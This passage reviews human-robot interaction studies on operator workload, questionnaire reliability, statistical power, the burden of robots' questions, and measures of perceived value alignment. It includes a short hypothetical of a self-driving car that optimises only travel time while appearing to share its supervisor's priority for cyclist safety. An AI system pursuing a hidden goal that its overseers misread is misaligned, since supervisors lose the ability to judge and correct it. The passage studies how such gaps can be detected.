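Participants finished faster and spent fewer steps intervening with BlenDAgger. The workload result of 0.54 means that the ratings are about 1.9 times as likely if the methods impose the same workload as if the workloads differ. Someone who initially gave a difference a 50% chance should now give it 35%, which is far from ruling it out. The paper's statement that blending "does not result in an effect on subjective perceptions" is therefore too strong for every rating except smoothness.

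A study of 14 people could hardly have shown that two methods are equally demanding, even if they were. In an ordinary paired comparison of that size, a Bayesian t-test with standard default settings can't produce a Bayes factor below 0.27, even when the average ratings are identical. The study's own test used two sets of ratings per method, so its Bayes factor could go somewhat lower, but the range that counts as evidence against a difference was still narrow. The smoothness result, 0.26, is close to the strongest evidence against a difference that 14 people can provide.

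A large Bayes factor also doesn't mean a large effect. The experts' Bayes factor for time saved with BlenDAgger was 70.8, far higher than the novices' 13.3, but the saving was only 5.9%. Over two hours, that is about seven minutes, which an operator might not notice.

### Whether the statements in a scale belong together

Adding up several ratings makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha is the usual check. For $k$ statements with similar spread and an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, it is approximately

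$$A = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

The scale for knowing when to correct had an alpha of 0.83, which implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between its three statements, so people who agreed with one mostly agreed with the others. The scale for whether the robot helped had an alpha of 0.48, or an average correlation of about 0.24, so answers to its three statements were only weakly related. The other two scales had alphas of 0.77 and 0.82.

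The weak scale is the one that most closely measures what blending changes. It may be weak because its statements are hard to apply to HG-DAgger, in which the robot contributes nothing during a correction. Some participants may have rated HG-DAgger poorly for that, while others may have considered how well the robot worked between corrections. Whatever the reason, the score mixes different opinions, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting it.

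A low alpha can also come from a simple mistake. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a scale for perceived safety had an alpha of −0.27 because one item ran in the opposite direction to the rest. Reversing that item's scores raised alpha to 0.72. Short scales and small samples are a more common problem. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), a study of conversations with a chatbot, reports an alpha of 0.477 for a three-question safety scale, with a very wide margin of error. It attributes this partly to the small number of questions and participants, and partly to the questions covering different things.

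Alpha rises as statements are added, even if they are no more closely related. Eight statements with an average correlation of 0.24 would reach 0.71, just above the 0.7 that researchers usually consider acceptable. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Four Years in Review* and recommend factor analysis, which tests whether the answers reflect one underlying attitude or several.

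### How robot studies misuse rating scales

Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is a set of statements about one attitude. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher adds up the ratings. Errors in single answers then tend to cancel out, and several statements can cover more of a complicated attitude such as trust. Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction, from 2016 to 2019, that used such ratings. Only three had both designed and tested their scales properly.

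Some of the faults concern terminology, such as calling a single statement a Likert scale, which 29% of the papers did. Others affect the results. About 18% of the papers used fewer than four statements to measure something complex, and 56% ran tests that assume a particular distribution without reporting whether the data fitted it. About 31% gave means and standard deviations for single statements, although the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not equal the step from "disagree" to "neutral".

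The figure of three in 110 overstates the problem, because the review counted an unreported check as an error and statisticians still disagree about some of the rules. Schrum and colleagues say their review does not refute any paper's conclusions, and admit they broke the rules in their own earlier work. The 11% of papers that tested several statements separately without allowing for the extra chances of a false positive are more worrying. When the reviewers applied a strict correction to those papers, about 40% of the reported results were no longer significant.

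By these standards, BlenDAgger's questionnaire is better than most. It uses three statements per scale, offers seven response options (the reviewers recommend five to nine) and reports every alpha, including the poor one. The recommended minimum is four statements per scale, and the PVP study falls further short of it, with only one question for each of its three measures.

The reviewers also advise using established scales where possible. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) describes an online catalogue that makes this easier. A panel of experts scores each published scale on 13 questions about how its developers built and validated it. A scale earns a point on a question if the original paper merely includes relevant information, so a high score is better evidence of thorough documentation than that the scale works with supervisors of learning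 robots.

### What fourteen people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022, *Have I Got the Power?*). Power depends on the number of participants and the size of the difference. If the number of participants is fixed, researchers can calculate the smallest difference they have a good chance of detecting. The online guide *Reporting Power Analyses* calls this a sensitivity power analysis.

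When each person rates both methods, the relevant size is $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. For a conventional test with a 5% cutoff, the smallest detectable value is approximately

$$d \approx \frac{t_{0.975}+t_{0.80}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people and the two $t$ values come from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 14 people, this gives $(2.16+0.87)/\sqrt{14} = 0.81$. For five people, as in the PVP study, the exact answer is 1.68.

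If the changes in people's workload have a standard deviation of 15 points on the 100-point scale, a study of 14 people has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 12 points, and a study of five has the same chance of detecting a drop of about 25. A drop of 7.5 points might still be worth having, but detecting it with 80% power would take 34 people. A study of 14 would fail to detect it about six times in ten.

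This calculation is only a rough guide to BlenDAgger, which used a Bayesian analysis instead of a conventional test. Bartlett and colleagues exempt Bayesian studies from power analysis. But in a sample this small, a Bayes factor of 3 is harder to reach than the 5% significance cutoff, so the study was probably no more sensitive than the calculation suggests.

A small study with low power is also more likely to detect a difference when chance has exaggerated it, so the true savings in time and intervention steps may be smaller than the measured ones.

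Researchers in the field often don't explain how they chose their sample sizes. Bartlett and colleagues found that only five of 68 papers reporting experiments at two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported a power analysis, and two of those did it after the experiment. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (2025) checked every article published in the journal *Human Factors* in those years and found that most did not mention practices such as explaining the sample size.

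Some recent robot studies explain how they chose their sample sizes. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many participants it needed, which gave 27 and 28, and recruited 32. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, calculated that it needed 12 people and added three as a margin, but that was enough to detect only a large effect. A study whose small sample is justified by a power analysis can therefore still miss modest differences in burden.

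### Why the work fell and the ratings did not

The simplest explanation for the workload result is low statistical power, though the same 14 people were enough to show a difference in time and steps. The software logged time and steps in every attempt, but participants gave ratings only once after every five attempts, so the study could easily have missed a modest fall in workload.

The single session may also have hidden a difference between the methods. Participants had only two practice runs with each method, on a controller that was probably new to them. If learning to use the controller was the hardest part, workload would have been high with both methods. More experience could reveal a benefit from blending, or it could remove one because practised operators need less help.

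Another possibility is that blending changes too little of the job for people to notice a difference. With both methods, the participant watches the robot throughout and must notice each error, and the NASA-TLX rating covers this work as well as the corrections. If corrections take up a third of the session and blending shortens them by a quarter, it saves only a twelfth of the session. Blending might also add to the workload, since the arm no longer moves exactly as the person commands, but the study did not measure that separately.

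The smoothness ratings are the best evidence that people's impressions can differ from what the machine does. At the start and end of interventions, the jump from one command to the next was 57% smaller with BlenDAgger. For the novices, the Bayes factors for a difference were 15 at the start and extremely high at the end. Yet their ratings gave evidence against any difference in perceived smoothness, and the scale's good alpha of 0.82 rules out unreliability as the explanation. Inferring from the logs that the robot felt smoother would therefore probably have been wrong. However, the logged measure covers only the first and last step of each intervention, while participants may have judged the whole movement.

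The effort measures also do not show whether the novices supervised the robot well. The researchers had hoped that seeing the policy's contribution during a correction would help people judge when to start and stop, but the results on timing were inconclusive, and the researchers did not count missed interventions. Participants may have intervened for fewer steps because blending fixed errors faster, or because they let go sooner and trusted the robot to finish the correction. Deliberately introducing the same errors in both conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

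## What a robot's question costs the person who answers it

A person can help a robot by answering its questions, such as what a food is called, which of two movements is better or which shelf a mug belongs on. Answering usually takes less time than taking over the controls, but the person still has to stop, understand the question and think of a reply.

### Four ways to teach

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, divide teaching methods into four types: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. They tested a simple version of each in two tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags and captioning photographs.

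| Type | Landing task | Caption task | Possible answers for a ten-step flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a one-word caption | 1,048,576 |
| Categorising | Give a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give a caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 |
| Sorting | Pick the better of two flights | Pick the better of two captions | 2 |
| Evaluating | Mark the best stretch of a flight with a slider | Mark the parts of the photograph that best justify a caption | 55 |

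The last column assumes four possible controls at each step, so showing allows $4^{10}$ different flights. The figure for evaluating is the number of unbroken stretches that the slider can mark. Koppol and colleagues expected workload to rise with the number of possible answers and the length of the answer, which would make showing the hardest.

The study classes corrections, including takeovers, as evaluating. But someone who takes the wheel also shows the car how to drive, and the study's evaluating tasks involved no correcting, so the results are a poor guide to takeovers.

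The researchers recruited 150 people online and, after discarding partial and duplicate responses, analysed results from 144, half for each task. Everyone answered five questions of each of the four types, with the order of the types counterbalanced. While answering, they did a second task to measure their workload, pressing a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. They rated their confidence after every question, and their mental effort, frustration and ease of use after each type.

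Evaluating did worst on almost every rating. In both tasks, people found it the most effortful, frustrating and needlessly complex, and it took them the longest. Showing was among the easiest, even though it had a million possible answers. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people landing a spacecraft take mental shortcuts instead of considering every possible flight.

The reaction times do not match these ratings. In the caption task, people noticed the pink circle sooner while evaluating than during any other type, so by this measure the type they rated hardest was the least demanding. In the landing task, the only significant difference was that people reacted more slowly while showing than while categorising. Koppol and colleagues point out that evaluating took longer, which may have given people more chances to respond to the circle. It could also matter that someone steering with the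 keyboard has to find a moment to press another key, while someone marking a still photograph can look up at any time. The paper's conclusion that evaluating imposes the highest cognitive load therefore depends on the ratings.

Preferences did not simply follow effort either. In the landing task, people ranked sorting above categorising, even though sorting took longer and they rated it as harder work. They ranked showing first for landing but third for captions, where they preferred categorising. Evaluating ranked last in both tasks.

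Koppol and colleagues report how confident people were in their answers, not how good the answers were, and a person can be confident about a bad landing. The study also did not test which type of question teaches a robot best. The types differ in how much information one answer conveys. Choosing among $4^{10}$ flights can convey as much as 20 yes-or-no answers, while a thumbs-up conveys only as much as one. Twenty easy questions may therefore be more work for a person than a single demonstration.

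### Predicting the cost of a question

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that considers the burden on its user when deciding whether to ask a question. The robot, developed at Cornell University, feeds people who cannot feed themselves. Its Kinova arm picks up bites of food with a motorised fork, using one of six combinations of tilt and rotation. A carrot requires force and a fork turned across its length, while soft banana requires a tilted fork. When the robot meets an unfamiliar food, it can experiment, which may damage the food, or ask the user which combination to use.

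To measure the burden of answering a robot's questions, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, such as cerebral palsy or a spinal cord injury, and 89 people without. Three occupational therapists also took part, restricting one arm to simulate the effects of a stroke. For about an hour and a half, participants answered questions from a supposed robot every one or two minutes. Some were multiple choice, such as naming a food in a picture. Others asked participants to draw a box around a food, or to explain in their own words why the robot had failed to pick something up. Each kind had easy and hard versions. Between questions, participants had nothing to do, did sums or transcribed a video, since people often do something else while they eat.

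After every question, participants filled in a short version of the NASA-TLX. The researchers combined three of the ratings into a workload score between 0 and 1:

$$W = 0.4 \times \text{mental demand} + 0.2 \times \text{time pressure} + 0.4 \times \text{effort}.$$

Participants also rated their frustration, but the score leaves it out. A question that is easy to answer but irritating therefore counts as cheap.

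The people with mobility limitations and the therapists had an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treated nearly 5,000 individual ratings as independent, even though each person without limitations gave about 48 of them. On one item, people with limitations also rated how "mentally or physically demanding" the task was, while people without limitations rated only how mentally demanding it was. This difference in wording could by itself account for the 0.04 gap.

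The researchers then fitted a model that predicts workload at time $t$:

$$W_t = \gamma W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{q}_{t-i} + c.$$

Here $W_0$ is the person's starting workload, and $\mathbf{q}_{t-i}$ describes the difficulty and type of any question the robot asked $i$ steps earlier, along with what else the person was doing. Each step lasts ten seconds, and $H$ is the number of earlier steps the model includes. Regression on the ratings gives the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constants $\gamma$ and $c$.

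On data held back from training, the model fitted to all participants had a typical error of about 0.24, compared with 0.30 for guessing an average value every time. The error is still six times the difference between the two groups. A model with $H=1$, which leaves out all earlier questions, predicted about as well as the best models that included up to five minutes of history. The data therefore give little sign that questions wear people down as they accumulate, although each condition lasted only five and a half minutes, which may be too short to tell.

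### When the feeding robot asks

The robot estimates each action's chance of success, $\hat r$, and a margin of uncertainty, $m$, which shrinks as it gains experience with similar food. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest estimate and $a^-$ the runner-up. The robot calculates

$$G = (\hat r_{a^-} + m_{a^-}) - (\hat r_{a^*} - m_{a^*}),$$

which is how much better the runner-up would be if it were as good, and the favourite as bad, as the margins allow. It asks for help when

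$$G > wW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is the predicted workload if it asks now, and $w$ sets how heavily that workload counts.

Suppose the robot is looking at a slice of banana. Its two best actions have estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, each with a margin of 0.3, so

$$G = (0.5 + 0.3) - (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.5.$$

With $w = 1$, the robot asks if the predicted workload is 0.4, but tries its highest-rated action if the predicted workload is 0.6. For a carrot, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 and margins of 0.1, $G$ is −0.2, so the robot would not ask however low the predicted workload was.

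The rule uses $G$ as a stand-in for the benefit of asking, but $G$ measures doubt about which action is best. If both actions had an estimate of 0.9 and a margin of 0.3, $G$ would be 0.6 and the robot would ask, though either action would probably work. In one simulated run, $w$ was 4, so a predicted workload of 0.4 would require $G$ to exceed 1.6. Two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so $G$ can be that high only when the margins of uncertainty are very wide.

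The robot may also underestimate how much work its questions create for the user, especially one who is watching television. It always uses the predicted workload of an easy multiple-choice question put to someone with no other task. But it actually asks how to pick up the food, which is closer to one of the hard, open-ended questions in the online study.

### Fewer questions and fewer successful bites

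Banerjee and colleagues first tested the rule in a simulation based on recorded attempts to pick up 16 foods. They trained the workload model on data from three groups of people and compared the results with those of robots that never asked and robots that always asked. The table shows the average success per attempt on banana and carrot, which the robot had not been trained on.

| Robot | Share of foods it asked about | Success per attempt |
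|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.29 |
| Selective, model from people with limitations and therapists | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Selective, model from all participants | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Selective, model from people without limitations | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Always asks | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With the model fitted to ratings from people with limitations and therapists, the robot asked few questions and did scarcely better than one that never asked. It would save these users some effort but give them more failed bites. That might be a fair trade if questions burden them much more than they burden other people, but the evidence for this is thin. From a starting workload of 0.5, constant questions raised the simulated workload to the maximum of 1.0 under this model but lowered it to 0.23 under the model from people without limitations. The groups' real ratings differed by only 0.04. The exaggeration may come from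 fitting dozens of weights to the smaller group's 705 ratings.

The researchers also scored each strategy as 0.7 times the success rate minus 0.3 times the rise in workload. With the model based on people without limitations, selective asking scored 0.593 and always asking scored 0.591. With the model based on people with limitations and therapists, selective asking scored 0.342, slightly below never asking (0.354) and always asking (0.359). All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the simulation, selective asking was a compromise between never asking and always asking, and did not clearly beat either.

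The selective robot did better with real people. Nineteen users, 18 without mobility limitations and one with multiple sclerosis, tried all three robots on banana, carrot and cantaloupe, answering questions by voice. The selective robot's success rate was 26% higher than that of the robot that never asked. The robot that always asked was slightly more successful, but the selective robot's effect on workload was 47% lower. In most trials the selective robot asked only about the banana, the food that was hardest for the robot without help.

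The user with multiple sclerosis rated workload as low with all three robots, including the one that always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions were simple to answer, and that someone who often requests help in daily life may find them less of a burden. This result is the opposite of the assumption in the simulation, though one person's ratings are not enough to refute the model. The user also said that wearing sensors such as an EEG to measure workload would add stress, which supports the choice to predict workload without them.

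### Questions during the housework

The users of the feeding robot had nothing else to do during the test, so its questions could not interrupt another task. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that come while someone is busy. Its household robot needs to learn facts it cannot reliably get from appearance, such as who owns a mug and where it belongs. The user wears smart glasses that let the robot see what they see. Language-model software lists the facts the robot lacks about an object and gives each fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to the current activity and one for usefulness in later tasks. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest product. If the user is drinking from a cup, for example, the robot might ask what they usually drink from it.

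Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied three boxes of five objects in a mock home, using a different teaching method for each box. In user-led teaching, they volunteered information as they tidied, and the robot asked nothing. In post-task questioning, the robot asked its questions after everything was in place. With EgoAsk, it asked during the tidying. In both questioning methods, the robot sought the same information and asked at most three questions per object. The researchers balanced the order of the methods and which box went with which method.

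After each round, participants completed the six NASA-TLX items and nine items about the burdens of teaching, all on seven-point scales. At the end, they ranked the methods.

| | User-led | Post-task | EgoAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Monitoring for gaps in the robot's knowledge | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Reconstructing the context (one item) | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
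| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The overall workload scores are almost identical, although the methods burdened people in different ways. The NASA-TLX covers the whole round, which was mostly the same tidying each time. It has no item about people remembering what they did with a sketchbook or worrying about what they forgot to mention.

The clearest difference is in monitoring for gaps in the robot's knowledge. Without questions, people had to guess what the robot needed to know. One participant realised only when asked that the robot might need to know what a laptop was for. However, one of the three monitoring items is about whether the person had to supply or confirm information proactively, which almost describes user-led teaching, so high agreement was likely from the start. The item about worrying that the robot had missed something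 is better evidence, and it shows the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues had also planned to combine three items into a score for reconstructing the context, but the items had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.28. They asked whether people had to recall the situation in which they had handled the object, whether they had to work to confirm which object they were describing, and whether they found it difficult to give accurate information. These are different problems; one participant, for example, knew which object the robot meant but still had to remember what they had done with it. Answers to the third item also varied little, with 78% of them either 1 or 2. The researchers therefore analysed the items separately, and only the one about recalling the situation differed significantly across the three methods.

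Recall was hardest when the questions came after the task. But in that condition people also moved away from the table and answered all the questions in one batch, so the delay may not be the only cause.

The evidence on interruption is weaker. A test across all three methods found no significant difference ($p = 0.096$). A direct comparison of EgoAsk with post-task questioning gave $p = 0.046$, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. The prototype's slowness may also have caused some of the interruption. One participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

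Most people preferred EgoAsk despite the interruptions. One said they would "rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards". Another liked being able to answer while holding the object. Those who preferred post-task questioning valued finishing the job first and answering in comfort, and those who preferred user-led teaching valued control. Letting people postpone a question might suit more of them than any fixed timing.

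Hu and colleagues did not measure how accurate or complete the robot's knowledge was, so the study does not show how well participants taught it. The participants could not judge the robot's knowledge well either. One complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered.

### Whether the easiest way to teach gives the best data

A well-phrased question asked at a bad moment could seem more or less burdensome depending on the study. Koppol and colleagues measured effort, time and frustration when answering was the main task, so there was little for a question to interrupt. The Cornell score would include any extra effort or time pressure but not the annoyance. Only EgoAsk has items about the interruption itself. None of the three studies compared how well different kinds of answers taught a robot. Banerjee and colleagues' robot acted on its users'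 answers, but those answers were all of one kind.

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023) did make such a comparison in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*. They had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars. The other group watched two attempts at a time and chose the better one, which Koppol and colleagues would call sorting. Teaching ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

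Preference feedback produced the first hit after about half as many attempts. But the two groups' feedback went to different learning algorithms, which might have caused the difference. To check, the researchers ran each algorithm 30 times with cameras instead of people, using the distance between the ball and the cup as feedback.

| | Star ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt with the first hit, taught by people | 36.0 | 18.9 |
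| Attempt with the first hit, taught by cameras | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Share of attempts that hit, taught by people | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Share of attempts that hit, taught by cameras | 0.25 | 0.19 |

With the cameras, the star-rating algorithm had a significantly higher share of hits, so the preference algorithm was not always better. People gave good data when they stated preferences but not when they gave star ratings. Interviews suggest this was because their rating standards changed. Several people gave five stars to a near miss early on but later reserved five stars for a hit, and the algorithm could not account for the change. Comparing two attempts avoids this problem because it does not require a rating scale.

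The advantage was in the number of attempts. Teaching time did not differ significantly, averaging 432 seconds with preferences and 389 with stars. People who compared attempts also replayed them more often.

The two groups' ratings of workload, usability, satisfaction and the robot's success did not differ significantly. Average workload on a five-point version of the NASA-TLX was 2.06 for preferences and 1.91 for stars. The preference group rated the robot's success slightly lower, at 3.73 compared with 4.18, though their robot hit the cup more often.

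This is weak evidence that the two methods feel the same. Each person tried only one method and had nothing to compare it with. If the groups were equal in size, a workload difference had to be at least about two-thirds of a point for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In Koppol and colleagues' landing task, where everyone tried both methods, people rated choosing between two flights as more effortful than giving one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Comparisons may therefore take the teacher a little more effort per answer, but Hindemith and colleagues' preference group needed only about ten to reach the first hit, while the group giving star ratings needed 36.

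## Asking whether a robot shares the supervisor's goals

A supervisor who has corrected a robot or answered its questions still has to judge whether it now does what they want. Suppose a supervisor wants a self-driving car to leave cyclists plenty of room, even if that makes the trip slower. The car has learned only to save time, but it has left plenty of room so far because the roads have been quiet. The supervisor sincerely rates the car as perfectly aligned, but the rating depends on a false belief about the car's goal. To detect such cases, researchers need to measure what supervisors believe about a robot as well as how much they approve of it.

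### Questionnaires about trust and values

A single question, like the compliance item in the PVP study, cannot separate a robot's aims from its skill. Trust questionnaires use more items but have other problems. One of the most widely used, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The first five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and the other seven express trust. There is evidence that this fixed order pushes answers upwards, so shuffling the statements is safer.

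Moritz Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire has separate scales for factors such as the system's reliability, its predictability and its developers' intentions. A driver could report that a car brakes dependably but that its maker cares too little about cyclists. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) responds to the concern that existing questionnaires may still miss what is particular to working with an autonomous teammate.

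A person can trust a machine's competence without believing that it has the right priorities. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a questionnaire about alignment, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. The researchers collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, cut them to 274 and had seven experts rate how relevant each one was. About 600 people then watched or read about one of six AI systems, including a self-driving car and a household robot, and rated it on the 106 most relevant items. After a factor analysis and a check on 259 new people, 13 items remained.

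Eight of these concern whether the system understands the person, such as whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The other five concern whether its actions match what the person wanted, such as whether it "led me away from what I wanted". People answer each item on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers reverse the scores on the five action items, average each set, and then average the two results.

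To check that the scale responds to behaviour, the researchers showed people one of two videos, filmed from inside an autonomous car as it turned left across traffic. One car took a risk, while the other waited for the oncoming traffic to stop. The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on the action items but only 0.24 higher on the understanding items. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the careful car would give a higher action score than a random viewer of the risky car about 72% of the time. For understanding, the figure is 57%, barely better than chance. Researchers can therefore use the scale to compare groups, but one supervisor's score is weak evidence about one car.

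Hegemann and colleagues treat the careful car as the aligned one without asking viewers how they would weigh safety against delay. A viewer in a hurry might prefer the risky turn. The test therefore shows that people rate the two cars differently, but not that their ratings depend on how well a car matches their own priorities.

The wording also casts some doubt on the two-part structure, which may partly reflect how people respond to positive and negative statements. All five action items are negative and all eight understanding items are positive, so someone who tends to agree with everything will get a high understanding score and a low action score. The researchers removed the only positively worded action item, about whether the person can influence the system, because it fitted poorly in the check.

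Action scores correlated at 0.64 with total scores on Körber's trust questionnaire, and understanding scores correlated at 0.60. Each score therefore shares roughly two-fifths of its variance with trust, so perceived alignment and trust are related but separate measures.

### An adviser that adopts the person's priorities

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi, Lyons, and Yang, 2023) tested whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities. The robot gives advice and does not act alone, so rejecting its advice takes the place of an intervention.

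The participant guides a soldier through a simulated town to search 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat, and the adviser recommends either using an armoured robot or going in without it. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses five points of health. The participant makes the final choice and has to finish quickly while keeping the soldier healthy, with no set rule for weighing one goal against the other.

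The software represents a person's priorities as a weight of $w$ on health and $1-w$ on time. In the researchers' simulations, the expected loss is $10wp$ for going in unprotected, where $p$ is the chance of a threat, and $10(1-w)$ for using the armoured robot. At a site with $p = 0.6$, someone with a health weight of 0.8 has an expected loss of 4.8 unprotected and 2 with the robot, so they prefer to use the robot. For someone with a health weight of 0.3, the losses are 1.8 and 7, so they prefer to go in unprotected.

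The adviser infers $w$ from which recommendations the person accepts. It assumes that people follow its advice with a probability equal to their trust, $t$, and otherwise choose for themselves. Let $q_a(w)$ be the chance that someone with weight $w$ would choose action $a$ unaided. If the adviser recommends $a$, it updates its estimate by

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b_{\text{old}}(w) \times \begin{cases} t + (1-t)\,q_a(w) & \text{if the person accepts,} \\ (1-t)\,(1-q_a(w)) & \text{if the person refuses,} \end{cases}$$

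where $b(w)$ is the probability it assigns to each possible weight.

Suppose the adviser assigns equal probability to weights of 0.8 and 0.3, trust is 0.5, and it recommends going straight in at the site above. With the simulation settings, a refusal raises the probability of the 0.8 weight from 50% to over 99%. Acceptance raises the probability of the 0.3 weight only to 65%, because the person may simply have trusted the advice. If trust is 0.9, acceptance raises it to just 52%, so it reveals almost nothing about the person's priorities.

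The researchers compared three versions of the robot. The non-learner assumes the person shares its fixed priorities. The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's priorities and uses them to predict the person's trust and choices, but still bases its advice on its own priorities. The adaptive learner adopts the estimated priorities as its own. Every participant completed one mission with each version, in counterbalanced order.

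In the first experiment, with 30 students, the learning began from an estimate based on earlier participants, most of whom cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 other students from the same university, it began with every weight equally likely. Participants rated their trust on a slider after each site. After each mission, they answered a nine-item trust questionnaire, six items on their willingness to rely on the adviser, and five of the six NASA-TLX scales (all but physical demand).

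| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust after each site (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74 | 71 | 68 |
| Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 37 | 34 | 39 |
| Team performance | 61 | 60 | 56 |
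| **No starting information (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust after each site (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 35 | 35 | 61 |
| Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

When the adviser started with no information, adapting to the person's priorities raised trust, agreement and willingness to rely on it, and lowered workload. A version that estimated those priorities but didn't act on them did hardly better than one that didn't learn at all, so the benefit came from acting on the estimates. But even the adaptive version scored below the midpoint of the reliance scale.

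Adapting brought no benefit when the adviser already had a good estimate. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable, though one such result among seven measures could be chance. People also trusted the non-learner with a good estimate more than the adaptive learner that started without one. This comparison was between different groups of people, but it suggests that starting with a good estimate helps more than learning during the task.

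### Agreement without better results

In the second experiment, participants thought they performed better with the adaptive learner, but their measured performance did not differ significantly. The performance score combined remaining health and time, weighted by the priorities each person stated before the mission. It was 46 with the non-learner and 52 with the adaptive learner. With only 24 people, the study would usually have missed a six-point gain unless their scores were very consistent from one mission to the next.

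The fall in workload partly reflects the same optimism, because the workload score includes people's ratings of their own performance. These ratings improved, and frustration fell.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a follow-up chapter, reports the second experiment again and offers an explanation for participants' trust in the adaptive learner. The drone's reports usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whatever the adviser recommended, and the adaptive learner matched those choices more often. On this account, people trusted it because it recommended what they were going to do anyway. Such an adviser is pleasant to work with but adds little, and it would also recommend what someone with poor judgement was already going to do.

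The chapter also simulates trust between a person and an adviser with different priorities. These differences reduced trust only when threats were common, which the cost formulas help explain. An adviser with a health weight of 0.5 compares a cost of $5p$ for going in unprotected with 5 for protection. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, protection never has the lower cost. A person with a weight of 0.8 wants protection whenever $p$ is above 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The two therefore agree at nearly every site in a safe town, where the drone mostly reports low numbers, but disagree at most sites in a dangerous one. For the same reason, an hour of supervising a car on quiet roads may reveal little about whether it shares the supervisor's priorities.

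Shared priorities did not guarantee trust either. Trust was generally low when both the simulated person and the adviser were extremely cautious. The person judged each recommendation by its outcome, although the adviser had based it on probabilities. Every time the armoured robot went into an empty building, the advice looked like a waste of time, even though the person would have approved of the reasoning behind it.

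### Testing what people think the robot is pursuing

Participants in these experiments did not know which version they were working with, and their trust ratings do not show what goals they thought it had. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose four tests of what a person believes a robot's goals are. They assume that the robot maximises a reward that is a weighted sum of several features, such as speed or distance from obstacles.

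| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes in their own words what the robot considers and what matters most | Overlap between the person's features and rankings and the robot's |
| Feature selection | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes false ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Preference | Picks the best of several routes by the robot's standards | Share of correct answers |
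| Demonstration | Performs the task as the robot should | The reward earned, compared with the best possible |

The overlap is the number of features and rankings that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a car gives clearance more weight than speed, and speed more weight than comfort. That makes three features and three pairwise rankings. A supervisor says that the car gives weight to speed and clearance, with more on speed. Two features match and the ranking is wrong. The two descriptions contain seven distinct features and rankings, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

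The demonstration score is

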